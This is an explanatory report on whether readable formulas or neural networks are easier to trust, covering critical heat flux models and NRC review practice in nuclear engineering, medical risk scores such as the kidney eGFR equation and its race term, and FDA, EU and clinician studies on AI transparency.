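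The gap was larger on 224 British experiments from the 1960s that none of the models had seen, where the plain network had an average error of 7.8% and a hybrid built on the Biasi correlation had 3.6%. The correlations alone were off by about 9.5%, excluding cases where they predicted a critical heat flux of zero.

A low average error can hide large individual errors. In the test on the US data, the Bowring correlation's largest error was 109% and the plain network's was 68%, but the hybrid that combined them was once off by 607%, at a very low CHF. Engineers could prevent this by capping the hybrid's correction at, say, 20% of the correlation's value, though they would lose some accuracy where the correlation is poor.

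### From tubes to fuel bundles

Reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods, and water flows through the channels between them. In *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026) tested models trained only on tube data against eight experiments with a 25-rod bundle. They report a mean error of 1.3% for a hybrid based on the lookup table, but overestimates and underestimates cancel in that figure. The average size of the error was 6.4%, compared with 14.8% for the plain network and 24.9% for W-3. However, the hybrid overestimated the CHF in six of the eight experiments, which is dangerous, while W-3 underestimated it in all eight, which is safe but wastes power.

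The September 2026 study by Furlong and colleagues is much larger, with 4,863 experiments on square bundles:

| Model | Average error | Share of predictions off by more than 25% |
|---|---|---|
| W-3 | 31.7% | 49% |
| Bowring correlation | 54.1% | 65% |
| Lookup table | 28.6% | 46% |
| Neural network, without heated length | 25.9% | 39% |
| Neural network, with heated length | 21.8% | 32% |
| Network correcting the lookup table, without heated length | 22.6% | 29% |
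| Network correcting the Bowring correlation, without heated length | 39.1% | 57% |

The plain networks outperformed W-3, even though engineers developed W-3 for bundles and the networks were trained only on tube data. This is evidence against the idea that a readable, physically motivated formula will work better in new conditions. The networks also did about as well with uneven heating as with even heating, unlike the network in the NEA's tests on unevenly heated tubes. A hybrid is a safe choice only if the equation inside it is reliable, and the hybrid built on the Bowring correlation did worse than the lookup table alone.

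The networks' advantage was much smaller in bundles, though. Without heated length as an input, a plain network's error was 31% lower than the lookup table's in tubes but only 10% lower in bundles. Fewer than half of the input combinations in the bundles lay inside the region covered by the tube data. In a third of the bundle cases, the diameter was larger than any in the tube data. Diameter also didn't mean quite the same thing in bundles, where engineers have to calculate an equivalent diameter for the gap between rods.

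Some of the error comes from the simulation that supplies the models with local conditions. In one bundle, changing one coefficient for how water mixes between channels altered the calculated margin by more than 45%. Engineers who can read the CHF equation still depend on this simulation, a large code that nobody works through by hand.

### What an error costs in safety margin

Engineers express the margin as the predicted CHF divided by the actual heat flux. The less accurate the model, the higher this ratio has to be. Suppose a model predicts a CHF of 3,000 kW/m² and the true value varies around the prediction in a bell curve. To be 95% sure of staying below the true CHF (regulators also ask for 95% confidence in the estimate), engineers can allow:

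highest heat flux = predicted CHF × (1 − 1.645 × standard deviation of the error)

| Standard deviation of the error | Highest heat flux (kW/m²) | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,750 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 2,510 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 2,010 | 1.49 |

Cutting the error from 10% to 5% allows about 10% more heat. The real gain would be smaller, because extra heat produces more steam and usually lowers the CHF.

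Bias uses up margin too. If the model with the 5% spread also predicts 5% too high on average, the highest safe heat flux falls from 2,750 to 2,610, which cancels more than half the gain. If nobody notices the bias and the plant runs at 2,750, the chance of exceeding the true CHF is about 24% instead of 5%.

If engineers know how large a model's error is, they can keep a plant safe with a less accurate equation by running it at lower power. A plant owner might reasonably give up a few per cent of power for a formula that reviewers can check line by line. Hospitals can't make the same trade, because treating more patients to be on the safe side exposes some of them to needless harm. Since every extra error affects a patient, a readable medical score has to come much closer to the black box's accuracy to be the better choice.

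The margin has to be based on the model's error under the conditions of use. Margins based on the tube tests would be far too small for the bundles, whichever model engineers chose, and they would need bundle experiments to find the correct figure because they could not get it from reading the equation. Readability is worth the most where experiments are impossible or very expensive, as in some severe accidents, because one of the few tests left is to check whether the model's trends make physical sense, which someone can do only if the equation is short enough.

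## What does a nuclear regulator ask before relying on a model?

American regulators have been deciding for half a century whether to rely on fitted equations for the critical heat flux (CHF). *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, 2019) explains how engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make these decisions, and lists about 40 industry reports on such models, the oldest from 1970. Most of the engineers' questions are about experiments rather than the formula, which suggests that being able to read a model is not their main reason for trusting it.

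### Which parts are rules

General Design Criterion 10, a federal regulation, requires designers to leave enough margin that the fuel stays within specified limits during normal operation and foreseeable disturbances, such as a turbine trip. Other regulations require plants to have safety limits and quality assurance for the analysis behind them.

The NRC's numerical test for CHF models, the 95/95 criterion, comes from its Standard Review Plan. The plan is guidance, so an applicant may propose another way to satisfy the regulations.

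The framework in the 2019 document has less force than either. The NRC described it as an account of past practice and staff experience when inviting comments on it. The NRC's website lists only the March 2019 draft by Kaizer and colleagues, and no final version seems to have followed.

### How the safety case works

The framework is a template for a safety case. Its single top-level goal is that the model can be trusted for its intended use. Kaizer and colleagues split this goal into subgoals, which must each be necessary and together be sufficient, so that if they are all true, the goal is true. They keep splitting the subgoals until evidence can settle each one directly.

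The framework's practice example is driving over a bridge. The drive is safe if the bridge can carry the car and no natural disaster strikes during the crossing. Someone who objects that this leaves out other drivers could add a subgoal for them. For each subgoal, the framework ranks possible evidence from weak to strong. For a commuter, it may be enough that the bridge held yesterday. At a meeting of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2019), Kaizer said that soldiers moving a nuclear weapon would probably want a recent inspection. The ranks have no magnitudes, so level 2 is better than level 1 but not twice as good. The final decision is yes or no.

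For a CHF model, the splitting ends in 34 points:

| Subgoal | Points to prove | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The test data are appropriate | 13 | The laboratory's measurements are accurate; the test bundle has the same spacers as the reactor fuel |
| The modellers built the model logically | 5 | The formula has the necessary inputs; the modellers explain how they fitted its numbers |
| The validation is sufficient | 16 | The tests cover the conditions in the plant; nobody has found a region where the model is unsafe |

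The applicant, often a fuel supplier, assembles the evidence, and an NRC reviewer judges it. Kaizer told the committee that one reviewer who had the framework took less than half as long as another who did a similar review without it. He also finds the framework useful for explaining a problem to a senior manager, who can follow one branch of the argument and understand the reason for a decision without learning the rest of the subject or reading the equation.

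Anzalone pointed out that a reviewer following the framework can find it hard to let extra caution in one place make up for a gap in another. Dennis Bley, a committee member, worried that people might discover a missing subgoal only after something had gone wrong. Kaizer agreed that the list was probably incomplete, but said that publishing it lets other experts find what is missing.

### What the NRC's engineers ask about the formula

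Only two of the 34 points concern the mathematical form directly:

| What the applicant has to show | Weakest evidence | Middle level | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form contains all the necessary inputs | It includes everything the experiment measured | It includes the inputs that earlier models used and that experts think matter most | First principles show that nothing is missing |
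| The reasons for choosing the form are logical | A description of its basis | An account of how the modellers developed it, with a justification of its essential elements | A very thorough history of the form and the reasons for it |

NRC staff have usually accepted the middle level for both. Kaizer and colleagues know of no model that has reached the strongest level on inputs, because nobody fully understands why boiling stops removing heat effectively.

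Neither point requires that a person can work through the formula. Kaizer and colleagues argue that a modeller could even guess the formula's form and its numbers. They see no reason to disallow the guess if it has been properly validated, behaves physically over its range and has a known uncertainty. Reviewers also give a formula no credit for looking like physics, because they assume that it can predict only what validation has shown. A modeller who believes that an equation captures the physics could support that by fitting it to very little data and then predicting a wide variety of other tests. Panczyk and colleagues did nearly the opposite, fitting their KAN equation to 70% of the data.

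Kaizer and colleagues expect a model's form to produce smooth trends between the data points, with no sudden jumps, and no negative, complex-valued or absurdly large predictions in the conditions where engineers will use it. The printed KAN equation for fuel temperature, which jumps by about 100 degrees, would fail a test like this.

### Range of validity

Applicants usually state a model's range as a lowest and highest value for each input. With two inputs this gives a rectangle, and with three a box. A computer can easily check whether a case is inside, but some corners of the box may contain no data. If all the low-pressure tests had low flow and all the high-pressure tests had high flow, a case with low pressure and high flow would be inside the box but far from any experiment.

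Kaizer and colleagues therefore distinguish the box from the smaller region where the plant is expected to operate, and want the tests to cover that region well. Applicants usually show this with a plot for every pair of inputs, or 15 plots for a model with six inputs. The plots can still miss a gap that appears only when three or more inputs are considered together. No fixed rule sets how many tests are enough, so reviewers compare the coverage with that of models they have already approved.

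Where tests are scarce, the applicant can show that the plant cannot reach those conditions or that the model errs on the safe side there. For example, modellers often make the predicted CHF fall to zero when the flow stops. This is safe even without data, because boiling can still cool a surface in still water, which keeps the real CHF above zero. The NRC has usually also expected the computer code to report an error, and sometimes to stop, when a case is outside the range where the model applies.

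### The 95/95 criterion

The criterion in the Standard Review Plan is a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest fuel rod stays below the CHF. To show this, engineers first compare the model with experiments. In one of Kaizer and colleagues' examples, a test bundle has 25 rods, with 36 channels for the water between and around them. The computer code divides each channel into 48 heights, so the model makes 1,728 predictions, but the experiment gives only one measured CHF to compare them with.

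To measure the model's error, engineers use its prediction at the point where the ratio of predicted critical heat flux (CHF) to local heat flux is lowest, even if boiling failed elsewhere in the test. They will not know in advance where boiling would fail in a reactor, so this shows how large the error is in practice. The error also depends on the code that calculates the local conditions. If that code changes for a pressurised water reactor, engineers generally have to work out the error again, even though the equation is the same.

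They then divide the measured CHF by the predicted CHF for each test. A ratio below 1 is on the unsafe side, because boiling failed at a lower heat flux than the model predicted. If the ratios follow a bell curve, the calculation is:

95/95 value = average ratio − k × standard deviation

minimum permitted margin = 1 / (95/95 value) + any extra allowance

The margin is, as before, the predicted CHF divided by the actual heat flux. If engineers knew the average and standard deviation exactly, k would be 1.645, and 95% of the ratios would be above the 95/95 value. They have to estimate both from a limited number of tests, so they use a larger k from statistical tables. With an average of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and the margin rounded up, the results are:

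| Tests | k | 95/95 value | Minimum permitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.396 | 0.808 | 1.24 |
| 50 | 2.065 | 0.835 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1.927 | 0.846 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.727 | 0.862 | 1.17 |

If the model predicts a CHF of 3,000 kW/m², the plant may run at about 2,420 kW/m² if 20 tests support the model, or about 2,560 kW/m² if 1,000 tests do. The second 95% accounts for chance variation between samples. If many laboratories each ran 50 tests and calculated a limit this way, about 95% of them would get a limit strict enough to protect at least 95% of cases.

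When the ratios don't follow a bell curve, engineers can use a method that doesn't assume one. With 59 independent tests, the lowest ratio can serve as the 95/95 value, because the chance that all 59 are above the true cut-off is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. For boiling water reactors, the guidance more often leads to a different limit, which requires at least 99.9% of the fuel rods to avoid the transition.

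### Regions where the model errs on the unsafe side

A single limit protects the fuel only if the model's errors are similar under all conditions. Suppose 960 of 1,000 tests have an average ratio of 1.00, but the 40 at low pressure and high flow average 0.88, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.08. All the tests together give a limit of 1.18. Fuel running at that limit at low pressure and high flow would have about a 34% chance of exceeding the CHF, instead of 5%. The 40 tests alone give a limit of 1.41.

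Reviewers used to look for such regions by plotting the error against one input at a time. If 200 of these tests were at low pressure, their average would be 0.976, which is easy to overlook. Kaizer developed a method that examines up to three inputs at once and then applies a statistical test to any suspicious cluster. In recent reviews, reviewers have used it to find several unsafe regions that needed more analysis or testing. When they find one, the applicant has to increase the model's uncertainty there. Even if nobody finds an obvious unsafe region, reviewers can't prove that none remain.

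Applicants also have to compare groups of tests, such as those with different patterns of heating along the rods. If the groups differ, the worst one sets the limit. But more comparisons make false alarms more likely. With 14 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real is more than half.

### A KAN equation under review

Panczyk and colleagues were demonstrating a method, not applying for a licence, so their CHF equation could not be expected to pass a regulator's review. It is still useful to see which points it would fail and whether their neural network would do better.

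| Point to prove | KAN equation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The test bundle resembles reactor fuel | No, all the tests used single tubes | The same |
| The inputs are complete | The usual ones for a tube, but nothing about spacers | The same |
| The reasons for the form are logical | A program chose the functions that fitted best | A computer search chose the network's settings |
| Validation used separate data | 30% set aside, possibly also used to choose the model | 30% set aside |
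| The range is clear | Missing from the preprint | The same |
| No obvious unsafe regions | No search reported | The same |
| The trends are physical | Anyone can check them from the formula | A reviewer needs the code and has to sample points |
| The 95/95 limit is known | The figures needed to calculate it are missing | The same |

The equation has a clear advantage only on trends. The test data are the biggest obstacle for both models. For pressurised water reactors, the NRC has most often accepted tests on bundles identical to a symmetrical part of the real fuel. Kaizer and colleagues say a model is very difficult to justify for fuel very different from what was tested.

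Assuming unbiased errors that follow a bell curve, the published average errors suggest a minimum margin of about 1.18 for the equation and 1.04 for the network. But the equation's figure would be useless, because the outlet quality and the other inputs already contain the answer through the heat balance. This is what happens to the margin for a tube with a measured CHF of 3,091 kW/m², based on the trial values calculated earlier for the KAN equation and W-3:

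| Actual heat flux (kW/m²) | True condition | Margin from the KAN equation | Margin from W-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,530 | About half the CHF | 0.35 | 3.27 |
| 2,700 | 13% below the CHF | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| 3,500 | 13% above the CHF | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 4,000 | 29% above the CHF | 0.97 | 0.45 |

The KAN equation gives almost the same margin when the tube is safe, at 13% below the CHF, as when it has already overheated, at 29% above the CHF. It gives its lowest margin at about half the CHF, where the tube is safest.

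The NRC's questions might not expose this. The usual comparison uses data from each experiment at the power where boiling failed, which is where the KAN equation is accurate. The NRC also asks whether any inputs are missing, not whether one gives away the answer. Tests in which conditions change over time would probably reveal the fault, because some stop short of the CHF and the equation would predict failures that did not happen. However, the NRC has often accepted models for pressurised water reactors without such tests. A reviewer would then have to recognise the heat balance in the list of inputs, which requires knowledge of physics but not a readable formula.

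### What reading the equation adds

Reading an equation helps most where there are no tests. The KAN equation raises the term that contains most of the effect of flow to the fourth power, so when that term falls below zero, reducing the flow further raises the predicted CHF. For the longest tube in the data, with temperature, quality, pressure and diameter in the middle of their ranges, this happens in the bottom 3% of the flow range. From there down to the lowest flow, the prediction rises by more than 250 kW/m², although the heat balance requires the heat flux to fall by more than 90%. A plot of the model's errors would probably not show this, because the experiments are unlikely to include a tube with this combination of values.

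A formula can also be good evidence that a model is safe to use in a part of its input range where there are no data. If the whole expression is multiplied by the flow, for example, anyone can see that the prediction goes to zero when the flow does. A reviewer can also recalculate a few cases by hand to check that programmers entered the equation correctly.

None of this shows the reviewer how far the predictions are from real measurements. Kaizer told the committee that CHF models "live and die by the empirical data". Regulators have approved readable equations for decades, but only because applicants had tested them on suitable fuel, measured their errors and kept the equations within their limits. An unreadable model with the same evidence would meet most of the framework's points, whereas readability alone would satisfy very few.

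### Where regulators stand on AI

In a later, undated conference abstract, *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, Kaizer proposes extending this approach to machine learning. He argues that one framework should cover both machine-learned and physics-based models that predict physical quantities. He treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which people have knowledge beyond the current data. On this view, even a short, printable equation deserves extra trust only if its form reflects independent knowledge.

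The proposal also addresses Bley's worry about missing subgoals. Kaizer points out that most existing frameworks come from experience, so they may overlook errors that nobody has met before. He wants to derive the questions instead from axioms about what must be true of any credible model. The abstract does not list the axioms, so it is hard to judge whether they would catch a problem like the KAN equation's circular inputs. Kaizer chairs the AI subcommittee of an engineering standards committee, and his proposal is not NRC policy.

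Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has been studying AI since at least 2020. In 2023 it helped fund research on a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and developers work through a possible use of AI before anyone seeks approval for it. The consultancy Adelard wrote example safety cases to find out which parts would be hard to justify. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), commissioned by ONR, explains that developers often do not fully specify what an AI system should do, and that its reasoning is opaque. Both problems make hazards hard to identify, and testing can only partly compensate. Adelard recommends examining the whole system around the AI, including the people who supervise it, before concentrating on the AI itself.

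Adelard also uses "symbolic" differently, reserving it for systems that people write, such as expert systems. It classes models trained on data, even a simple linear regression, as non-symbolic. A KAN equation would therefore be non-symbolic even though it is a printed formula. This makes some sense for a safety review, because nobody specified in advance how the equation should behave. The report is advice to ONR and does not create new requirements.

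In RegLab, a sandbox run by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), regulators and companies from several countries discussed a hypothetical AI system that monitors plant data for signs of trouble. They considered explainable AI essential for supporting a safety case but insufficient on its own where the safety stakes are high, according to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. They also wanted representative data and defence in depth, which means several layers of protection so that no single failure leads to an accident. If the AI missed a leak, for example, ordinary alarms and automatic shutdown systems would still have to work. These are opinions about an imagined system, not trial results, but the participants included staff from the regulators who would have to approve a real one.

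A symbolic model has an obvious advantage when AI systems are asked to "show their working". But the request was for justifications that people can quantify and audit, and a formula without an error estimate or a record of its data would meet only part of it.

The NRC's position is less settled. In November 2026 it still described its regulatory approach to AI as "evolving". It now calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of September 29, but says the new term covers the same systems as before. Much of what it has published concerns its own use of AI. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reports how the agency uses AI to speed up reviews. The NRC (2026) also promised an update on its regulatory readiness at a workshop in September.

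According to Nuclear Engineering International, a review found the NRC's guides on safety-related software adequate for AI, though they might need additions. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the agency's 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing, which could also change the rules. For now, a company seeking approval for a new CHF model, whether an equation or a neural network, should probably expect questions much like the 34 points in the 2019 draft.

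## What do clinicians, patients and medical regulators need?

Clinicians use scores and equations on patients every day, often with only minutes to decide. Most clinicians did not build the models they use, and the patients affected have usually never seen those models.

### A points score for seizures

Some patients in intensive care have seizures with no visible signs. Doctors can detect these with an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, but few hospitals can monitor every patient for days. In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) built a points score, 2HELPS2B, to estimate who is most at risk.

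| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating EEG pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic discharges | 1 |
| One of three specific repeating patterns | 1 |
| A pattern with extra fast or sharp activity on top | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The total gives the risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total))

Suppose a woman with bleeding in the brain had a seizure in the ambulance, and the neurologist finds isolated discharges and one of the three specific patterns on her EEG. Her total is 3, so her risk is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Without the earlier seizure it would be 27%, and with none of these factors it would be 5%.

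The researchers' program chose the findings and their points together, and considered only small whole numbers for the points. Fitting decimal weights first and rounding them afterwards is simpler, but the rounding can lose accuracy. The researchers tested the score on 5,427 recordings. When comparing a patient who had seizures with one who did not, the patient with seizures had the higher score about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. The predicted risks differed from the actual rates by 2.7 percentage points on average.

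A nurse could add up this score in seconds but could not fill in the table, because recognising the patterns takes training. The steps that follow the findings are interpretable, but most of the expertise goes into identifying the findings.

### The race term in the kidney equation

The equation for kidney function has a longer and more troubled history. Doctors want to know the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it means infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the body clears it, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre, the standard equation from 2009 was:

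estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if the patient is Black

The equation included the last factor because earlier studies had found more creatinine, on average, in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* explains that researchers attributed this to presumed racial differences in muscle mass. The factor raised every Black patient's estimate by 15.9%, and a similar one in an older equation raised it by 21.2%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

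A higher estimate means healthier kidneys, so it could delay a referral. In the United States, patients generally start accumulating transplant waiting time once their estimate is 20 or lower. The table shows how this could affect an invented patient, a Black man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.6. The last row uses the replacement equation, as printed in the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)*.

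| Equation | Calculation | Estimated GFR |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^50 × 1.159 | 21.5 |
| 2009, without the race term | 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^50 | 18.6 |
| 2021 | 142 × 4^−1.2 × 0.9938^50 | 19.7 |

He gets no waiting time under the equation with the race term, but he does under either of the other two. Under the 2009 equation, a 50-year-old man reached the threshold at a creatinine of about 3.83 if he was Black and 3.39 if he was not.

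Anyone with the formula could do this arithmetic, which made the race term easy to challenge. Critics objected that race is a social category and that a single yes-or-no factor ignores the diversity within racial groups. It was also unclear how to apply the factor to people who identify as multiracial. Even so, the formula had been public for ten years before several American organisations began to reconsider it in 2019. Two kidney organisations then set up a task force, which compared 26 ways of estimating GFR and heard testimony from patients, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*.

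Deleting the term was the obvious remedy, and some hospitals did so. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, tested this against a new equation that they had fitted without race. They compared both with measured GFR in 4,050 people. The table gives the median errors in millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size:

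| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, without the race term | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

The 2021 creatinine equation divides the error between Black and non-Black patients but doesn't shrink the gap between them. When the researchers changed the share of Black participants in the fitting data, the error moved from one group to the other and the gap stayed the same. Somebody therefore has to decide which group bears the error, and the formula doesn't show which choice is right. Adding cystatin C, another substance in the blood, reduces the gap because it carries information that creatinine lacks.

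The choice of equation affects millions of people. In a sample representing American adults, the 2021 creatinine equation raised the estimated number of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from 4.6 to 5.2 million and lowered the estimate for other adults from 25.2 to 22.0 million. Errors in either direction can cause harm, because a missed diagnosis can delay treatment and underestimating kidney function can rule out useful drugs.

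*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* defends the old approach and argues that removing race could disqualify some ten million non-Black people from treatments. It favours separate equations for Black and non-Black people, which would minimise the bias in each group. *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, a page from NIDDK, the US government's kidney research institute, calls the bias from removing race small and acceptable for routine decisions, and recommends using both blood tests when possible. The effect also depends on the population. Among 21,617 adults in Amsterdam, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found slightly more kidney disease in people of African ancestry under the new equation, but hardly any change in the overall classification.

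The strongest argument for the readable formula is that hospitals could recalculate old estimates years later. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates in July 2022. From January 2023, according to SRTR (2024), the national registry of transplant recipients, Black candidates could have their waiting time backdated if their estimate had been above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or lower without it. Hospitals could check this from an old blood test and the patient's age and sex. They could have rerun a neural network too, but only if someone had kept the exact version and all its inputs.

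*Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time by June 2025. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, with no significant change for other candidates. The study had no randomised control group, but the difference between the two groups is fairly good evidence that the policy caused the increase.

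Because the equation was readable, people could easily challenge the race term and correct its effects. But they were still slow to notice the problem, and they needed measured GFRs to find out what the alternatives would do.

### When American law leaves the checking to clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software for health professionals, provided that they can check the reasons for its advice themselves. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

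| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals | Using a radiologist's written findings | Analysing the scan |
| It works from medical information | A single blood glucose result | A stream of readings from a glucose monitor |
| It supports a health professional's judgement | A ranked list of arthritis treatments | An insulin dose calculator for patients |
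| The professional can independently review the basis for its advice | Options for kidney failure, matched to named guidelines | Follow-up options after a mammogram, from inputs it does not adequately disclose |

The FDA doesn't interpret the last condition as requiring a symbolic model, although it sounds as if it does. The agency recommends a plain-language account of the general method, which may be machine learning, along with the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends telling clinicians which inputs the software needs and whether any are missing for their patient. This advice applies however complex the software is, and even if its workings are secret.

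A neural network could therefore qualify while a readable model fails. One of the guidance's failing examples ranks depression treatments by their results in clinical studies. It discloses which patient information it uses, but it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. A short formula with no account of its data would have much the same problem.

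The FDA also considers how urgent a decision is. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid regulation, but the same software remains a device if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that people in a hurry can't review the basis for advice and are more likely to follow it blindly. An app for the seizure score would probably remain a device for this reason, even though anyone can read the score and a neurologist would enter the findings.

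The FDA issued the current version of its nonbinding guidance on January 29, 2026, replacing one issued three weeks earlier. The National Law Review had pointed out that the earlier version still mentioned urgency under the third condition, possibly by oversight. The FDA removed that wording from its discussion of the condition, but urgency still counts under the fourth. The new guidance also relaxes the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation, as the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions.

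The exemption leaves clinicians to catch errors that the agency might otherwise have looked for before the software went on sale. This is a demanding task for a busy doctor, even if the model is readable.

### What regulators ask of medical AI

For AI that does count as a device, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* in 2024. Under its principles, manufacturers should tell each audience, including patients where appropriate, what the device is for, how they developed it and how well it performs. They should also explain the device's logic "when available", which allows for devices whose logic nobody can state.

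The EU's AI Act puts stronger duties on high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Manufacturers must make a system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. Their instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations, and any features that help explain its output. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

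The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The right covers only uses listed in the Act, so a patient could invoke it if a triage system put them at the back of the queue, but generally not for an ordinary AI-assisted diagnosis.

Neither the principles nor the Act requires a formula that a person can work through. Nor does the fullest scientific standard for medical predictors, Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of machine learning predictors*, which 35 specialists in computer models of the body supported. They define credibility as knowledge of a predictor's error for every possible input. Nobody can test every input, so they set out seven steps for estimating it:

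1. Define the use, and the largest error that would still leave the prediction useful.
2. Find a source of true values at least ten times more accurate than that limit.
3. Measure the prediction error across the range of inputs.
4. Identify the possible sources of error.
5. Estimate how much each source contributes.
6. Check that each kind of error is distributed as expected.
7. Consider what could go wrong in routine use, including patients outside the limits of validity.

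The error has to stay below the limit at every point tested. About 13% of the 2021 creatinine equation's estimates differ from the measured GFR by more than 30%, a margin that kidney specialists commonly use, so the equation would fail if that were the limit. Doctors still find the equation useful, so the standard is probably too strict for much of medicine. A required success rate, like the one nuclear regulators use, would be more realistic.

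Aldieri and colleagues are more convincing on the seventh step. They distinguish models built from established science, where theory indicates which inputs matter, from models fitted to data, which may omit an important quantity because it hardly varied among the people studied. A fitted equation, however short, is in the second group, along with neural networks. The kidney equation, for example, has no input for muscle mass, which could be such a quantity because muscle produces creatinine.

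They suggest adding a safety layer that compares each new patient with the people in the original data, and warns the clinician or withholds the prediction if the patient is too different. This would clearly be useful for the kidney equation. Inker and colleagues caution that their data came from adults who were not seriously ill in hospital, so the results may not apply in acute care, but the equation still produces an estimate for an intensive care patient. However, a safety layer needs more data than the model does. For a model with five inputs, it might need twenty measurements from every patient to identify those who are unusual.

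### Do explanations help clinicians to catch a faulty model?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers had made the model systematically biased. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of what the model had relied on.

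| What the clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Normal model | 75.9% |
| Normal model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased model worsened clinicians' performance far more than the normal model improved it, and the explanations barely helped. With the biased model, explanations improved performance by about 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even with a 7.2-point improvement, clinicians would have done worse than with no AI.

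According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations pointed to the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the highlighting didn't state a rule. A symbolic model with the same bias might have a line that adds three points for pneumonia to anyone over 80, which a doctor would be more likely to question. The experiment did not test such a model, and clinicians may overlook even a plainly printed term, since ten years passed before anyone seriously reconsidered the kidney equation. The participants were also judging written cases, with no real patient to examine and no one to consult.

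Later research has mostly found the same pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Unaided, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The last gain was not statistically significant. All of them worked through the three conditions in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the scans again. Only eight of the roughly 50 studies in the review had a low risk of bias.

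Explanations have appeared more helpful in studies where the AI was always right. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explained advice led to more accurate decisions, but the researchers used only cases where the advice was correct. Anything that makes people follow correct advice, including misplaced trust, will improve their accuracy. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a better test, in which researchers secretly shuffled the reasons for an AI's insulin doses to find out whether doctors were reading them. They did this for only ten cases, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

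*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that clinicians' acceptance of a model depended more on its performance and their existing attitudes than on how the explanation looked. Some clinicians needed a lot of time to understand the model and rushed the questionnaire, and they would probably have less time on a hospital ward.

The FDA's exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for advice won't rely on it too heavily. These results weaken that assumption but don't refute it, because software that analyses X-rays can't qualify for the exemption, and a doctor with a named guideline and time to read it is much better able to check the advice than one looking at a heat map.

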